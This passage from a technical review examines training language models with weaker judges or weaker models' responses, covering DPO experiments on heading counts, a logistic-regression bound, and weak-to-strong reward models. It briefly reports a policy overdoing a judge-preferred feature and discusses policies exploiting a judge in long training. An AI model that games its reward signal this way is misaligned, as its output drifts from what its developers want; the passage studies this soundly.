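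But imitation can't explain all of the improvement. The trained policy scored 36.1 on AlpacaEval 2, twice Qwen 3B's score. Llama 3.2 3B was slightly worse than the policy at grade-school math, yet training the policy to prefer Llama 3.2 3B's responses to those of the 1B model raised its score from 76.0 to 81.5.

### Why a difference can matter more than quality

SFT makes the policy imitate a response, including its faults. DPO increases the probability of one response relative to another, so the faults they share largely cancel out. The policy therefore learns mainly from how the better response differs from the worse one, and it can go further in that direction than either response.

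Geng and colleagues showed this with the number of bold headings in a response. Before training, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote an average of 5.9 headings per response. They trained it on responses with only two or three headings.

| Training | Headings per response afterward |
|---|---|
| SFT on responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 3 | 6.1 |
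| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |

The policy learned from the pairs that more headings were better, but not when to stop adding them. After training, it turned nearly every word into a heading. If a judge reliably prefers something harmless in moderation, such as a little more detail, the policy could overdo it in the same way.

A similar control used ordinary responses. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score rose from 63.9 to 64.3 when it was trained to prefer its own responses to those of a 3-billion-parameter model. With the labels reversed, its score fell to 63.2. The direction of the preference therefore mattered, although the gain was small.

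Geng and colleagues also proved a version of the claim for logistic regression, a simple model that sorts inputs into two classes. A student learns to prefer the answers of one teacher to those of a worse teacher. Let α₀, α_c and α_r measure how closely the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher align with the correct solution, where 1 is perfect. Training for a suitable length of time improves the student, with high probability, if this quantity is positive and the problem has enough dimensions:

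κ = (α_c − α_r)(1 − α₀²) − α₀ · overlap

The overlap measures how far the difference between the teachers' errors points in the same direction as the student's own errors. For example, a student with α₀ = 0.8 is right about 80 percent of the time, and teachers with α_c = 0.5 and α_r = 0.3 are right 67 and 60 percent, respectively. For these values, the first term is 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.072.

If the errors are unrelated, the second term averages zero, and its magnitude is typically about 0.06 with 100 dimensions and 0.02 with 1,000. κ is therefore positive about 88 percent of the time with 100 dimensions and nearly always with 1,000. Two teachers can improve a student that is better than both of them, unless the difference between them reinforces the student's mistakes. Training for too long also lets the student learn the teachers' errors.

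In their experiments with language models, Geng and colleagues tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models. Results improved as the average difference in quality between the paired responses grew to about 0.55 on a five-point scale, then leveled off. Training the policy to prefer the 72-billion-parameter model's responses to those of the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model made it worse. The researchers suggest that DPO lowered the probability of responses that were much better than the policy's own. Correctly labeled pairs of excellent responses therefore don't always help a weaker policy.

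### Reward models trained on a weaker model's labels

A developer could also use a weak model to label the training data for a larger reward model. Burns and colleagues (2023) introduced this approach as *weak-to-strong generalization*. According to Tao and Li, the 2023 study found a noticeable gap between models trained on weak labels and models trained on human labels, in tasks that included reward modeling. Tao and Li question accuracy as the measure, because human preferences are noisy.

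*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the benefits carry over to new data. A teacher with 1 or 1.7 billion parameters learned from half of a preference dataset and labeled the other half, and a student with 8 billion parameters learned from those labels. The researchers measured both models' accuracy on the same dataset and on others meant to capture the same quality, either helpfulness or harmlessness, but did not train any policies.

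Students often beat their teachers on the dataset used for training, but the advantage sometimes shrank or disappeared on other datasets. A Qwen student trained on Anthropic's harmlessness data was 1.48 points more accurate than its teacher on that data, but only 0.52 points more accurate on another safety dataset, RAIL. In another case, a student trained on one safety dataset did slightly worse than its teacher on Anthropic's data.

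On its original dataset, that second student had recovered 1,537.5 percent of the performance gap. This measure divides the student's gain over its teacher by the gain of an equally large model trained on human labels. If the student gained 1.5 points, for example, the model trained on human labels gained only about 0.1. The percentage is huge mainly because the larger model gained so little from human labels on that dataset, where the 1.7-billion-parameter reward model was already almost as accurate as the 8-billion-parameter one.

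Le and colleagues suggest that training on weak labels replaces some of the student's general knowledge with features of one dataset. Their remedy, ANCHOR, penalizes the student when its internal states move away from those of the pretrained model. It was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons with other methods. However, results varied across datasets. A Qwen student trained with ANCHOR on one helpfulness dataset beat its teacher by 4.69 points on a second dataset but scored 2.61 points below it on a third.

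If a student's advantage over its teacher is specific to one dataset, it may also disappear as the policy's responses change during fine-tuning. The larger reward model would then take more compute to run without training the policy any better than its teacher would.

### Conditions for a win

In the successful experiments with preference pairs, the weak judge or rule was most reliable when the responses clearly differed. The researchers either chose such pairs, such as the best and worst of five responses, or used a labeler that erred mostly on close pairs.

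The policy also had little opportunity to exploit the judge, because the researchers fixed the labels before each round of training and ran only one to three rounds. The small PPO reward model for extracting causes is an exception, but it could check each output against a reference answer. Without a reference answer, a small reward model can be much less stable in long training, as the 7-billion-parameter one in *Nemotron-Cascade* was. The 13-billion-parameter reward model whose PPO policy beat DPO on the same preference pairs was as large as the policy.

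Task-specific data also helped. OPT-125M and Pan's specialists were trained on preferences from the same domain in which they were compared with much larger, prompted models. Pan's small general model lost most of that advantage, and even the specialists scored 11 points below the 70-billion-parameter model on chat.

The weaker setup also lost to the strong baseline when its responses were too poor. Qwen 1.5B, which generated the chosen responses, scored 11.4 points below the policy. Training on those responses improved the policy by 2.1 points but left it 3.7 points behind the official Tülu 3 model.

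Training with PairRM gave worse results than training with ArmoRM, even though the responses in each pair were clearly different and training ran for only one round. These conditions can make a weak judge useful without making it as good as a stronger one. The stronger judge also takes fairly little compute here, since it scores roughly 300,000 responses once, before training begins.
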